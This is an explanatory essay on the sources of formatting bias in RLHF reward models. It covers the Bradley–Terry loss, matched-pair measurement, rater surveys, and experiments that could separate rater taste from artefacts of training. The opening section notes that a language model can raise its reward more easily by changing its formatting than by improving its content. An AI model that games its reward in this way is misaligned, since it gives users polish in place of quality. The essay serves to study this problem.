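# Where reward models' formatting bias comes from: rater data or model generalization

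## Reward models and how their formatting bias is measured

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, an estimate of how good the answer is. Developers use this score in place of a person's judgement. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a procedure for training chatbots and other large language models, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers also use the scores to choose among several answers from a language model, keeping the one with the top score.

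Many reward models give higher scores to answers with lists, bold text or other visible formatting, even when the content is no better. Formatting here does not include length. The preference affects training because, as Zhang, Xiong and colleagues argue in *From Lists to Emojis* (2024), a language model can change its formatting much more easily than it can improve its content.

The source of the preference is less clear. The people and AI systems that labelled the training data may have liked formatting, and the reward model may have learned to copy them. Or the reward model may have developed the preference during training, from labels that never favoured formatting for its own sake. The remedy depends on the source, because new raters will not fix a flawed training objective, and an unbalanced set of answers will remain a problem if only the objective changes.

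### From labelled pairs to a score

To build training data for a reward model, developers collect prompts and obtain two answers to each, usually from language models. A rater picks the better answer, and the two answers with that label form a preference pair. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) lists human annotators and a carefully prompted language model as the usual raters, sometimes used together.

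The label contains very little information. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), even when raters grade answers on a scale of one to five, developers mostly keep only a record of which answer scored higher. When raters rank more than two answers, developers split the ranking into pairs. The InstructGPT project collected rankings of four to nine answers per prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs.

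The reward model itself begins as a pretrained language model, a network that has already learned to predict the next word from a large body of text. Such a network turns what it reads into a long list of numbers, the hidden state, and its last layer converts the hidden state into probabilities for the next word. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes the usual conversion: developers take off that last layer and put a linear layer with a single output in its place. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, write the result as

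r(q, x) = w · h(q, x) + b

where q is the prompt, x is the answer, h(q, x) is the hidden state once the network has read both, w is a list of weights of the same length as the hidden state, and b is a constant. Formatting has no separate entrance here. The asterisks that mark bold text and the hyphens that open list items are characters like any others, and they affect the score through the same hidden state as the facts and the grammar.

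To connect scores with raters' choices, developers assume the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for analysing paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A and B are two answers to the same prompt, r(A) and r(B) are their scores, and P is the probability that a rater picks A. The logistic function σ maps any number z to a value between 0 and 1 (e is the constant 2.718…). P is 0.5 when the scores are equal, 0.88 when A scores two points higher than B, and 0.12 when A scores two points lower. Adding ten to every score changes no prediction, because P depends only on the difference between the scores.

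Training then looks for scores that make the raters' actual choices probable. For one pair the quantity to minimise, the loss, is

L(θ) = −log σ(r_θ(y_c) − r_θ(y_r))

where θ stands for all the adjustable numbers in the network (w and b included), y_c is the answer the rater chose, y_r is the answer the rater rejected, and log is the natural logarithm. If the chosen answer leads by two points the loss is 0.13; if it trails by two points the loss is 2.13. The training algorithm averages the loss over all pairs and changes θ in small steps to bring the average down. Most developers make a single pass through the data, because further passes risk overfitting, in which the network learns accidents of the particular pairs.

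The loss does not depend on why a rater chose an answer. Suppose the chosen answer was more accurate than its rival, longer, and formatted as a list. Any change to θ that raises its score relative to the rival's lowers the loss, whether the change makes the network more sensitive to accuracy, length or list markers. Liu and colleagues give the similar case of a preferred answer that is both longer and more confident in tone. The score alone does not show which property produced it, so researchers need an experiment to find out.

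### Matched pairs and the win rate

The experiment compares two versions of one answer. A question about the benefits of exercise might get this reply:

> Regular exercise strengthens the heart, builds bone and improves mood.

Or it might get this one:

> Regular exercise:
> - strengthens the heart
> - builds bone
> - improves mood

To measure formatting bias, a researcher uses the reward model to score both answers in many matched pairs. The two answers in a pair have the same content and nearly the same wording, but only one has the formatting being tested. The win rate is the share of pairs in which the formatted answer gets the higher score.

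Zhang and colleagues had several open language models answer prompts from real users, picked out answers that contained a particular format, and removed it to make 200 matched pairs per format. They counted a tie as half a win. With 200 pairs, sampling error alone can move the measured win rate about seven points in either direction from a true rate of 50%, so a result of 55% could easily be chance, but larger departures are common. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) instead added structure to ordinary answers and reported an 89.5% preference for the structured version.

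A win rate counts every win equally, whatever its margin, so it differs from a Bradley–Terry probability. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, give an example in which the reward model FsfairX scored two answers to the question of why leaves change colour in autumn. A long answer with bold text and an invented "autumn hormone" scored −3.0312, and a short, plain and correct one scored −3.0468. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that gap means a 50.4% probability that the false answer is preferred, but a win rate counts it as a full win.

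### Why ordinary pairs mislead, and how rewriting twice helps

The two answers about leaves differ in truth, length, tone and bold text, so any of these could explain the gap between their scores. Natural preference pairs have the same problem. In user votes from LMSYS Arena, where the public compares chatbots' answers, Zhang and colleagues found that winning answers averaged 192 words and losing ones 160. Any format that tends to come with length will therefore look popular, whatever people think of it. Formats also vary by model. Google's Gemma models use emojis more than the Llama and Mistral models do, so comparing answers with and without emojis partly compares Gemma with its competitors.

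The same confusion enters when a researcher studies a reward model's scores on natural answers. The obvious method is to average the scores of the answers that have a list, average the scores of those that don't, and subtract. Imagine a reward model that awards one point per hundred words and ignores layout completely. If the answers with lists average 250 words and the others 150, the obvious method puts the value of a list at one full point. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, point out that more data does not cure this: even an infinite sample would settle on the wrong figure. What a researcher wants is the average treatment effect,

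average of [r(answer with the format) − r(the same answer without it)]

in which everything except the format stays fixed.

A natural answer exists either with the formatting or without it, so somebody has to write the other version. Removing bold only requires deleting the asterisks, but turning a list into prose requires recasting sentences. Researchers usually give that job to a language model, which tends to tidy up other things too. Reber and colleagues demonstrated this problem by planting typing errors in film reviews that began with a vowel, then asking OpenAI's GPT-4o to change only whether the review began with a vowel. In one case, GPT-4o changed the opening but also corrected the spelling, and the score rose from −7.6 to −5.6. Taken at face value, that pair would mean that opening with a vowel lowers the score by two points.

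Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators (RATE) addresses this problem by rewriting the text a second time. GPT-4o turned the corrected review back into one that began with a vowel. This third version kept the correct spelling and scored −5.6, the same as the second, so the estimated effect of an opening vowel was zero, which is about what anyone would expect. To measure the effect of lists, RATE has a language model rewrite a prose answer as a list, then rewrite the list as prose. It compares the list with the second prose version instead of the original, so any polish the rewriter adds should be present in both and cancel.

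The cancellation assumes that the rewriter's unrequested changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their effect on the score simply adds to the effect of the format. The first assumption may not hold for lists. A rewriter that turns an argument into bullets may drop a "because" or a "so", and when it turns bullets back into prose, it has to supply its own connecting words, so the two directions could easily introduce different changes. Reber and colleagues tested the method on sentiment, length, complexity and helpfulness, but not on lists.

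Bharadwaj and colleagues applied the method to list structure, and their paper shows small signs of how hard it is to change only the structure. In their sample pair about exercise, "improved mood" in the prose becomes "Mood elevation" in the list. More seriously, the second rewrite should remove the structure, but the instruction for it in their appendix is a copy of the one for removing flattery. This is probably a mistake in the appendix. But if they used the instruction as printed, some of the supposedly plain answers kept their structure, and the pairs do not isolate it.

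The measured effect of lists can also depend on whether they are removed from answers that had them or added to answers that had none, since a language model that wrote a list in the first place probably had list-like material to present. Reber and colleagues estimated the two effects separately and found that they can differ substantially. *From Lists to Emojis* uses pairs made by removing lists, while the pairs in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* are closer to adding them.

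### Two standards for calling a preference a bias

A formatting bias is a score difference caused by formatting alone, beyond what a stated standard would justify. Zhang and colleagues use indifference as the standard. If two answers have the same content, the reward model should favour neither, so the win rate should be near 50%, and a rate well above or below that is a bias. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar standard to length. It requires only that length make no difference when correctness is fixed, so that wordiness alone never decides between a right answer and a wrong one. Several recent reward models failed this test by giving correct answers lower scores for being wordy, which is the less commonly discussed direction of length bias.

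Reward models shouldn't always be indifferent to layout, because layout can make a response more helpful. A cook who needs to find step six of a bread recipe can do so faster in a numbered list than in a paragraph, so a reward model should score the list higher even though the words may be identical. Prose usually serves the reader better for an argument in which each step depends on the one before. A 50% win rate is therefore the right target only for a set of prompts on which layout helps nobody, or helps and hurts equally.

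Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore measure instead how well a reward model agrees with human choices on the same pairs. For each feature, they showed people 100 matched pairs, collected three judgements per pair, and took the majority. The ideal win rate by this standard is the human win rate. They also report a miscalibration rate, the share of pairs on which the model and the human majority disagree, because the two can have equal win rates and still disagree on many pairs. For example, if people and a reward model each choose the list in 70 pairs out of 100, they may still disagree on as many as 60 of them.

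Human judgments are a noisy standard for measuring bias. On the structure pairs, excluding ties and split votes, agreement among the three judges was 80.7%, counting a two-to-one vote as two thirds. This means they were unanimous on only about two pairs in five. Using their choices as the standard also means treating those choices as correct, including any that a hurried judge made because the list looked tidier.

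What a measurement can show about the origin of a bias depends on the standard it uses. A reward model that exactly copied its raters' liking for lists would have a bias, possibly a large one, when measured against indifference, but none when measured against those raters. Comparison with human choices can therefore show only what a reward model adds to or loses from the preferences of the people in the test, while the distance from 50% combines inherited and added preference. The comparison with human choices also assumes that the people in the test share the tastes of those who labelled the training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues recruited their judges for the structure pairs through Prolific, a website for paid studies, while the reward models they tested had learned from a collection of several older datasets. A gap between the judges and the models could therefore reflect a difference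 between groups of raters as well as a change made in learning.

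## Five possible sources of a formatting bias

A reward model's formatting bias has five possible sources. Labels can favour formatting because human raters like it, because AI raters like it, or because the better answers happened to have more of it. The reward model can also add a preference of its own, because of its training objective or because of what its network learned before it saw any preference pairs. The clearest way to define each source is by the single change to training that would remove its contribution, since that also suggests how to test for it.

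### Sources in the data

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, split the making of a preference dataset into three steps, which produce the prompt p, the answers r_A and r_B, and the label y. The probability of a particular combination is

Pr(p) · Pr(r_A, r_B | p) · Pr(y | r_A, r_B, p)

where the vertical bar means "given". A rater's liking for formatting enters only through the last factor. The first two determine what the rater has to choose between.

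Human rater taste is the effect that formatting has on a person's choice when the content stays the same. It includes sensible preferences, such as wanting a recipe in numbered steps, as well as careless ones. To remove this effect, a developer could have the same people label the same answers with the formatting hidden, then train the reward model on the original, formatted versions.

AI rater taste is the same effect in a language model that labels the data. Hiding the formatting from that model would remove the effect. It is listed separately because a developer can replace an AI rater or rewrite its instructions in an afternoon, and because people and AI raters may favor different formats.

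Response-pool correlation is a link between formatting and quality among the answers raters compare. If better answers tend to have more lists, answers with lists will win more often than they lose, even if no rater notices the lists. A developer could remove this source by changing the answers, for example by randomly presenting each one as a list or as prose. Raters who like lists would still favour them, but a list would no longer be a sign of better content.

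The answers in a dataset also limit what a reward model can learn from it, because labels contain no information about a feature that never differs within a pair. Raters for PRISM and Community Alignment, two datasets of conversations about values, had the same instructions. But Movva and colleagues found that PRISM's paired answers differed more in style, tone and willingness to answer, while Community Alignment's differed more in topic. This is probably because PRISM drew its answers from 21 language models, while Community Alignment asked one model for four answers with diverse values.

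### Sources in the model

The training objective can give weight to a feature that raters ignored, because the loss does not depend on why they chose an answer. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for a simplified model. The proof assumes that human preferences would stay the same if the misleading features changed but quality did not. Because this assumption excludes rater taste as a cause, the proof shows what can happen when raters are indifferent to those features, but doesn't establish whether real raters are indifferent.

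To remove this source, a developer would keep the same answers, labels and pretrained model, but change the training so that the reward model gives formatting only as much weight as the raters did. This is hard because the labels don't record the raters' reasons. Moya and colleagues propose adding ties, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ in the misleading feature, with the winner picked at random. A network that relies on the feature makes confident mistakes on the ties, which raises its loss.

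An inherited disposition is a tendency, carried over from the pretrained model, to score formatted text differently. For example, the network's hidden state might already group tidy layouts with expert writing, so training on almost any preference pairs would raise the scores of both. A developer could remove this source by using the same pairs and the same loss but starting from a pretrained model without the tendency. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) describes this type of experiment on values instead of formatting. The inherited biases persisted when reward models built on different pretrained models were trained on data from the same source and in the same quantity.

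A new pretrained model differs in its abilities as well as its tendencies, though. A model that is better at recognising correct answers has less need to rely on layout, so its formatting bias could shrink for that reason alone.

### How raters who ignore lists can teach a preference for them

Suppose a developer builds preference pairs from two language models, a strong generator and a weak one, with one answer from each in every pair. The strong generator uses lists in 60% of its answers and the weak one in 20%. Raters ignore formatting completely, and they choose the strong generator's answer 70% of the time. If one generator's use of a list doesn't depend on the other's, there are four kinds of pair:

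| Strong generator's answer | Weak generator's answer | Share of pairs | How often the listed answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| List | No list | 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% | 70% |
| No list | List | 0.4 × 0.2 = 8% | 30% |
| List | List | 0.6 × 0.2 = 12% | Both have lists |
| No list | No list | 0.4 × 0.8 = 32% | Neither has a list |

Only the discordant pairs, in which one answer has a list and the other lacks it, can make lists look good or bad. They are 56% of the data, and among them the listed answer wins

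(0.48 × 0.7 + 0.08 × 0.3) / 0.56 = 0.36 / 0.56 = 64.3%

of the time. Nobody in this example likes lists. They win because, in six discordant pairs out of seven, the list is in the strong generator's answer.

Suppose we train a very simple reward model on these labels that can detect only lists. It gives a score of w to an answer with a list and zero to an answer without one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the predicted chance that the answer with a list wins a discordant pair is σ(w), and the loss is lowest when this equals the observed 64.3%. The odds are 0.36 to 0.20, or 1.8 to 1, so w = ln 1.8, about 0.59. More pairs from the same two generators would only make this estimate more precise.

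If the reward model can also detect which generator wrote each answer, the best weight for a list drops to zero, because a list has no further connection with winning once the score accounts for the generator. The best weight for coming from the strong generator is ln(0.7 / 0.3), about 0.85. Detecting only lists reduces the average loss from 0.693, the loss for a model that detects neither feature, to 0.670, while detecting the generator reduces it to 0.611.

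Real reward models probably fall somewhere in between. For example, a model might identify the strong generator's answer from its content 80% of the time, with errors unrelated to lists. Even when the content points to the unlisted answer, the listed one would still win 54% of discordant pairs, so the list keeps some positive weight. Layout is also a clue to authorship in practice. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) documents differences between language models in how much they use headings, lists and bold text.

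If the two generators swapped their list habits, the same raters would choose the answer with a list in only 35.7% of discordant pairs, and an analyst might conclude that they dislike lists. Changing the generators could therefore help test why lists win. Their advantage should change if it comes only from the response pool, but at least part of it should remain if the raters like lists. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) assumes that the relationship between real quality and reward would hold under a change of rater or answer generator, and it treats formatting as one of the features outside that relationship.

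### Separating the generators in real data

A lopsided dataset therefore doesn't prove that raters like lists. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, Bharadwaj and colleagues found that raters chose the structured answer in 65.5% of discordant pairs. They treat this as a skew in human preferences, and it may be one, but raters who ignore structure produce almost the same figure in the invented example.

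Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, show experimentally that the answers alone can change what a reward model learns. They used UltraFeedback, a dataset whose answers are scored for truthfulness and for following instructions, and labeled pairs with a fixed formula that weighted these scores one quarter and three quarters. They varied only the correlation between the two scores in the training pairs. On test pairs with a negative correlation, accuracy fell from 64.5% when the training correlation was zero to 57.8% when it was 0.9. On new pairs like those in training, it fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%.

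Both features in that experiment were aspects of quality and affected the labels, so enough data could in principle separate them. But in the two-generator example, if a reward model can't detect quality, no amount of data from those generators will remove the weight on lists.

Analysts of public votes try to control statistically for which model wrote each response. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) fits a Bradley–Terry model to votes from its chatbot arena, with a strength for each chatbot and a weight for each style feature. The weight on lists was 0.111 when the only style features were types of formatting, and 0.031 when length was added. Length had a weight of 0.249. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) applies a similar method to 137,113 votes on 116 language models from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. One standard deviation more bold text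 was associated with 19% higher odds of winning after controlling for the language model and other types of formatting, and 11% higher odds after also controlling for length and several measures of language.

These adjustments remove only stable differences between language models. Every answer from the strong generator in the example was equally likely to win, but a real model does better on some prompts than on others. If it also uses more bold text in answers with more content, bold will still predict quality among its own answers. The remaining 11% could therefore be rater taste, response-pool correlation or both. LMSYS acknowledges that its analysis is observational and proposes randomized trials.

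### Hard cases

An AI rater's taste may have come from people. Suppose a developer trains a chatbot on human votes that favour lists, then uses that chatbot to label pairs for a new reward model. The new reward model's bias counts as AI rater taste, because hiding the formatting from the chatbot would remove it. Explaining the chatbot's own taste means asking the same question about an earlier round of training. Inherited dispositions can have a similar history. Zhang and colleagues started their reward models from a version of Llama 3 that Meta had already tuned as a chat assistant, so those models could have inherited earlier human preferences as well as patterns in ordinary text.

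Labels can also contain a pattern that no rater cared about. In the Community Alignment dataset, Movva and colleagues found that emphasising environmental sustainability lowered an answer's predicted win rate by 34 percentage points, with length held constant. When they read the examples, they found that sustainability was irrelevant to the prompts, so the raters seem to have been rejecting answers that strayed from the question. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, since three quarters of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. This is response-pool correlation, and training could turn it into a penalty that also applies where sustainability matters. The same analysis found a 19-point advantage for headings, lists and bold text in votes from LMSYS's arena, but the method can't show whether voters liked the formatting or something that came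 with it.

Sometimes raters prefer a format only for certain prompts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that people who write their own prompts also influence which answers they see. Their example is medical experts, who ask specialised questions, get answers full of jargon and like them. In the same way, people who ask for instructions probably see more lists and have better reason to want them. A reward model trained on their votes might then favour lists in answers to questions about philosophy. That bias would come partly from the raters' real preference and partly from a shortage of pairs that would correct it on other prompts.

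The hardest bias to classify is one that needs both a faint signal in the data and a pretrained model that readily learns it. Zhang and colleagues deleted every training example that contained bold text, and the resulting reward model still chose the bold answer in 57.5% of matched pairs. With 200 pairs, this is barely beyond what chance could produce. If the preference is real, it came from the pretrained model or from some related feature that remained in the data. Adding pairs in which the bold answer won, only 0.7% of the data, raised the rate to 88%. The pretrained model already used a lot of bold text in its own answers, which may be why so few examples were enough. But bold is easy to detect, so another model might have learned just as quickly. The experiment used only one pretrained model, so it can't distinguish these explanations.

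### Why blame does not divide into percentages

A formatting bias can't be divided into percentages by source when it needs several conditions at once. In the two-generator example, the list weight of 0.59 depends on three conditions: better answers have more lists, the loss gives weight to any useful clue, and the network can't recognise the better answer in another way. Changing any one of them reduces the weight to zero, so each would account for 100% of the bias and the shares would add up to 300%.

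Partial interactions cause the same problem. Suppose that the added pairs that raised the figure for bold text from 57.5% to 88% would have raised it only from 50% to 55% in a reward model built on a neutral pretrained model. (The last two figures are invented.) The combined effect of the added pairs and the receptive pretrained model is then 38 points. If we count the pairs first, they contribute 5 points, or 13% of the total. If we count the pretrained model first, the pairs contribute 30.5 points, or 80%. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, averages over the possible orders and here gives 47%. But that number doesn't describe what would happen to either reward model if a developer deleted the pairs.

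Even without interactions, the effects of features that usually appear together are hard to separate. Zilinskas and colleagues found no reliable evidence that combining formats had an additional effect of its own. But lists were associated with 16.8% higher odds of winning when tested alone, 6.6% when the analysis included other formatting, and 1.7% when it also included length and language. They warn against reading the first two figures as the separate contribution of lists. One can instead ask how much a particular change to a particular training run would reduce the bias, which has a definite answer.

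### Experiments that can tell the sources apart

Some common experiments don't separate these sources. A count of how often formatted answers win in a dataset reflects both rater taste and response-pool correlation. Adding pairs in which the formatted answer always wins shows how a reward model responds to such labels, but in ordinary data either rater taste or response-pool correlation could have produced similar labels. Deleting all the formatted pairs removes every direct signal about formatting, whether it came from people, AI raters or the response pool.

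Separating the sources requires an experiment that changes one thing and holds the others fixed. The simplest test for rater taste is to show raters pairs of responses that differ only in formatting. This can establish that the taste exists, but to measure how much it affects the reward model, a developer also has to train on labels from raters who couldn't see the formatting.

| Source | What the experimenter changes | What stays fixed | Result that would point to this source |
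|---|---|---|---|
| Human rater taste | The formatting that people see, using matched pairs | Content | People's win rate for formatted answers differs from 50% |
| AI rater taste | The formatting that the AI rater sees, using matched pairs | Content and the AI rater's instructions | The AI rater's win rate for formatted answers differs from 50% |
| Response-pool correlation | How often the better answers have formatting | Labelling rule, loss and pretrained model | The reward model's win rate on matched pairs follows the correlation |
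| Training objective | The loss, or the number of randomly labelled ties | Original pairs, pretrained model, and labels from raters known to ignore formatting | The reward model's win rate on matched pairs moves toward 50% |
| Inherited disposition | The pretrained model | Preference pairs, labels and loss | Win rates on matched pairs differ between pretrained models, including when the training data has no formatted answers |

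## How much human raters favour formatting

In most human-labelled datasets, the answer with more formatting wins more often than it loses. Its advantage varies widely, partly because some datasets contain few pairs in which formatting could matter. The surveys also adjust for different factors, which affects how much of the advantage could come from raters' taste.

### Counting formats in winning and losing answers

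The simplest way to measure raters' preference for formatting is to count how often each format appears in winning and losing answers. Zhang and colleagues did this for 49,865 pairs of answers from LMSYS Arena, written by more than 70 language models. Bold text and lists were more common in the winning answers. Links appeared in 1.20% of winners and 1.08% of losers (about 598 and 539 answers), a gap small enough that it could easily be chance. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people don't share GPT-4's preference for links and emojis.

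Counts like these don't show how consistently a format wins. Exclamation marks, for instance, appeared in 18.5% of the winning answers and 15.8% of the losing ones. If no pair had them in both answers, then 34.3% of pairs had them in only one, and that answer won 54% of the time. If 10% of pairs had them in both answers, then only 14.3% had them in just one, and that answer won nearly 60% of the time. The gap is 2.7 percentage points in both cases, because it equals the share of all pairs where only the winner had exclamation marks minus the share where only the loser did.

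Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, use much the same quantity but also report its two components. Their toolkit has a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read each pair and pick the answer that shows more of some trait, such as structured formatting. The model can also decide that the trait doesn't separate the two answers. The toolkit then compares these picks with the human labels:

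relevance = pairs in which the model picked one answer / all pairs

κ = (agreement − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5)

strength = κ × relevance

Agreement is the share of relevant pairs in which the human rater chose the same answer as the model. Cohen's kappa (κ) rescales agreement so that random choice scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 1. In a sample of 10,000 arena conversations from the summer of 2024, the two answers differed in structure in about 71% of pairs. Raters chose the more structured answer in 44% of all pairs and the less structured one in 27%, and the difference of 17 percentage points is a strength of 0.17. None of the 40 traits that Findeis and colleagues tested had a higher strength in the arena data.

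They ran the same analysis on PRISM and on MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 pairs labelled by both experts and non-experts. The win percentages in this table are calculated from their κ values, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Trait | Dataset | Pairs that differ | How often the answer with more of it wins | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured formatting | MultiPref | 47% | 75% | 0.23 (0.22 to 0.25) |
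| | Arena | 71% | 62% | 0.17 (0.16 to 0.19) |
| | PRISM | 20% | 73% | 0.09 (0.08 to 0.10) |
| Numbered lists | MultiPref | 30% | 70% | 0.12 (0.11 to 0.13) |
| | Arena | 48% | 58% | 0.08 (0.06 to 0.09) |
| | PRISM | 16% | 73% | 0.07 (0.06 to 0.08) |
| Bold or italics | MultiPref | 31% | 77% | 0.17 (0.16 to 0.18) |
| | Arena | 60% | 57% | 0.08 (0.06 to 0.09) |
| | PRISM | 2% | 68% | 0.01 (0.00 to 0.01) |

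Emojis had a strength of zero in all three datasets, which fits Zhang and colleagues' finding. But only 1–2% of pairs differed in emojis, so neither survey could have detected a modest preference for them.

### Why the preference looks weaker in some datasets

When two PRISM answers differed in structure, raters preferred the more structured one 73% of the time, against 62% in the arena. PRISM's strength score is half the arena's, but these percentages suggest that its raters care more about structure than that score indicates. The answers seldom differed in structure, probably because PRISM's conversations are about subjects like abortion and religion, which don't call for many lists. A reward model trained only on PRISM would have very few pairs that differ in bold text, perhaps 160 out of 8,000, though the answer with more bold text would be preferred in most of them.

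In the arena, by contrast, answers differ in bold or italics in 60% of pairs, but the one with more wins only 57% of the time. Careless voting by the public can't fully explain this weak preference. Random votes would pull every figure toward 50% and shrink every trait's advantage in the same proportion, but the drops from MultiPref to the arena were uneven. κ fell by about a third for factual correctness (from 0.51 to 0.35), by half for structured formatting, and by three quarters for bold or italics. Arena voters may care less about bold, or the bold answers in MultiPref may have been better in other ways.

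These figures can't distinguish between those two possibilities, because the toolkit doesn't control for anything else about the answers. The invented raters in the two-generator example ignored lists completely, yet they would have produced a strength of 0.16 for lists (36 wins minus 20 losses per hundred pairs), almost exactly the arena's figure for structured formatting.

There is some evidence that formatting accompanies quality in the arena. Findeis and colleagues found that the answer Gemini picked as more structured also tended to be the one it picked as more factually correct. They warn that Gemini's own biases may exaggerate the link. A language model that gives tidy answers too much credit for accuracy would produce the same correlation. When the researchers compared Gemini's picks with their own on 101 arena pairs, the picks matched 89% of the time on which answer was more structured,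 but only 64% of the time on which was more correct.

The narrow intervals in the table are also a little misleading. They account for chance in which pairs were sampled, but not for how the language model applied the phrase "more structured formatting". When Findeis and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini on 1,000 MultiPref pairs, the strength for expert raters was 0.12, compared with 0.22 or 0.23 using Gemini on the full dataset. The higher figure is more believable, because in the check against people GPT-4o-mini agreed with them in only 37% of pairs about whether the answers differed in structure at all. Still, differences of a few hundredths between datasets are probably not worth interpreting.

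### Adjusting for length and for the chatbot

Neither survey separates formatting from length. Movva and colleagues hold length constant and don't choose in advance which traits to test.

Their method starts by computing an embedding for each answer in a pair, which is a list of 1,536 numbers that represents the text's meaning and style. They subtract one embedding from the other to get a list of numbers that describes how the answers differ. Nobody can interpret these numbers directly, so they train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that reconstructs its input from a few features. It has 32 features, and on average only four can be active for any one pair. This limit pushes each feature toward representing a single recognisable difference, such as headings versus plain paragraphs. The feature's sign shows which answer has more of it.

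A language model then looks at five pairs in which a feature is especially large and writes a description of it. To check the description, another language model applies it to 300 other pairs, and Movva and colleagues drop the feature if the results don't match its values. None of these steps uses the raters' labels. The surviving features are what Movva and colleagues call measurable preferences, the differences on which a dataset could in principle teach something. To find the expressed preferences, the ones that raters' choices actually reflect, they fit

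P(A preferred to B) = σ(α + β·z + γ·ℓ)

where z is the value of one feature, ℓ is the difference in word count, and α, β and γ are fitted numbers. A positive β means that answers with more of the feature tend to win against rivals of the same length.

In the arena votes that Movva and colleagues analysed, the feature for headings, lists and bold text was active in 45% of pairs. Its 19-point advantage means that the more heavily formatted response won about 59.5% of those pairs and lost 40.5%. This win rate is only slightly below the 62% implied by Findeis and colleagues' figures, which are not adjusted for length. The similarity is weak evidence that length hardly matters, because the two analyses used different samples of votes, and Movva and colleagues had removed prompts with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding questions. Formatting may well count for more on the prompts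 that remained.

Formatting in place of prose was one of only two features that consistently predicted raters' choices across the datasets studied. The other was answering directly and staying on topic. Many other preferences reversed between datasets. Flippant jokes, for example, helped an answer on Reddit and in the arena but hurt it in HH-RLHF, a dataset that Anthropic collected for training chatbots. The consistent result for formatting is weak evidence of a widely shared taste, because better language models may format more everywhere and the regression doesn't include which model wrote each answer.

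LMSYS's style control was designed to rank chatbots as if they all wrote in the same style. It estimates a strength for each chatbot and a weight for each style feature. When length was included as a feature, lists had very little weight. Chatbot Arena later added a similar control for sentiment, according to Findeis and colleagues.

The LMSYS results and Movva and colleagues' 19 points are on scales too different for the contrast between them to show how much of the advantage was due to better chatbots. The 19 points compare answers that clearly differ in headings, lists and bold taken together, while LMSYS estimates the effect of each feature separately and measures each by degree.

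Even the small weight could partly reflect a correlation between formatting and quality in the response pool, because the adjustment removes only stable differences between chatbots. The weight for lists comes from occasions when a chatbot departs from its usual layout, and its answers may also differ in quality on those occasions. A chatbot that normally gives five tips in a list might write a vague paragraph when it doesn't know the subject, and the regression would then attribute part of the paragraph's low rating to the missing list.

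### When one language model writes every answer

Movva and colleagues report their largest advantage for lists in Community Alignment, where a single language model wrote all four answers to each prompt. The advantage there is therefore probably not due mainly to stronger models using more lists. With length held constant, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered an answer's win rate by 48 points, so the bulleted answer won roughly 74% of the time.

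Some of the 48 points may still come from content. The raters also strongly preferred direct, concrete suggestions (36 points) and disliked cultural or spiritual reflections that replaced practical details. Suggestions fit easily into bullets, and reflections usually come as prose. Since Movva and colleagues tested one feature at a time, the figure for paragraphs probably includes some dislike of vagueness. Only matched pairs, like those Bharadwaj and colleagues showed people, would remove this overlap.

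The result is nonetheless hard to explain if raters don't care about layout at all. The content they prefer would have to be very strongly correlated with bullets, within one model's output, to produce the 74% on its own.

### Differences between raters

Another way to look for differences in taste is to compare raters who judged the same answers. In MultiPref, two experts and two non-experts labelled each pair. Findeis and colleagues split each group's labels into two sets and found strengths for structured formatting of 0.22 and 0.23 among experts, and 0.25 and 0.26 among non-experts. This means that in pairs that differed in structure, experts chose the more structured answer about 74% of the time and non-experts about 77%. The groups were even closer on bold or italics, at 0.15 to 0.16 for experts and 0.16 to 0.17 for non-experts.

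Findeis and colleagues suggest that non-experts may follow simpler rules of thumb. Non-experts' preference for structured answers is slightly stronger than experts', as one would expect if people rely on layout when they can't judge the content. Experts still prefer structured answers, perhaps because they like structure too, or because the structured answers in MultiPref were better and the experts could tell. Because the comparison groups raters only by expertise, it can't show whether hurried raters rely more on layout or whether different instructions would have changed raters' choices.

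Individual raters differ much more than these two groups do. Movva and colleagues refitted their regression for Community Alignment with a separate β for each rater, assuming that these values follow a bell curve. For prose in place of lists, the curve had a mean of −0.37 and a standard deviation of 0.42. The next largest standard deviation for any feature was 0.22. A negative β means that the rater favoured lists, as most did, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs.

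The minority of raters who seem to prefer prose is some of the better evidence that raters have their own tastes in layout. If nobody cared about layout and lists won only because they came with better content, raters who were good at recognising better content would choose lists often, and raters who were bad at it would choose them about half the time. Neither group would consistently choose prose, as some people apparently do. Individual preferences seem stable enough to help with prediction. When the model learned a rater's own coefficient (β) for this one feature from 16 conversations, it predicted that rater's choices in other conversations slightly but reliably better. The feature's effect also varied with raters' age, education and gender.

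This argument has two weaknesses. The 18% is an estimate from the fitted curve, not a count of people. Raters in Community Alignment also started their own conversations, so someone who appears to like prose may just have asked about things that are better explained in prose. Giving every rater the same prompts and answers would be a fairer test.

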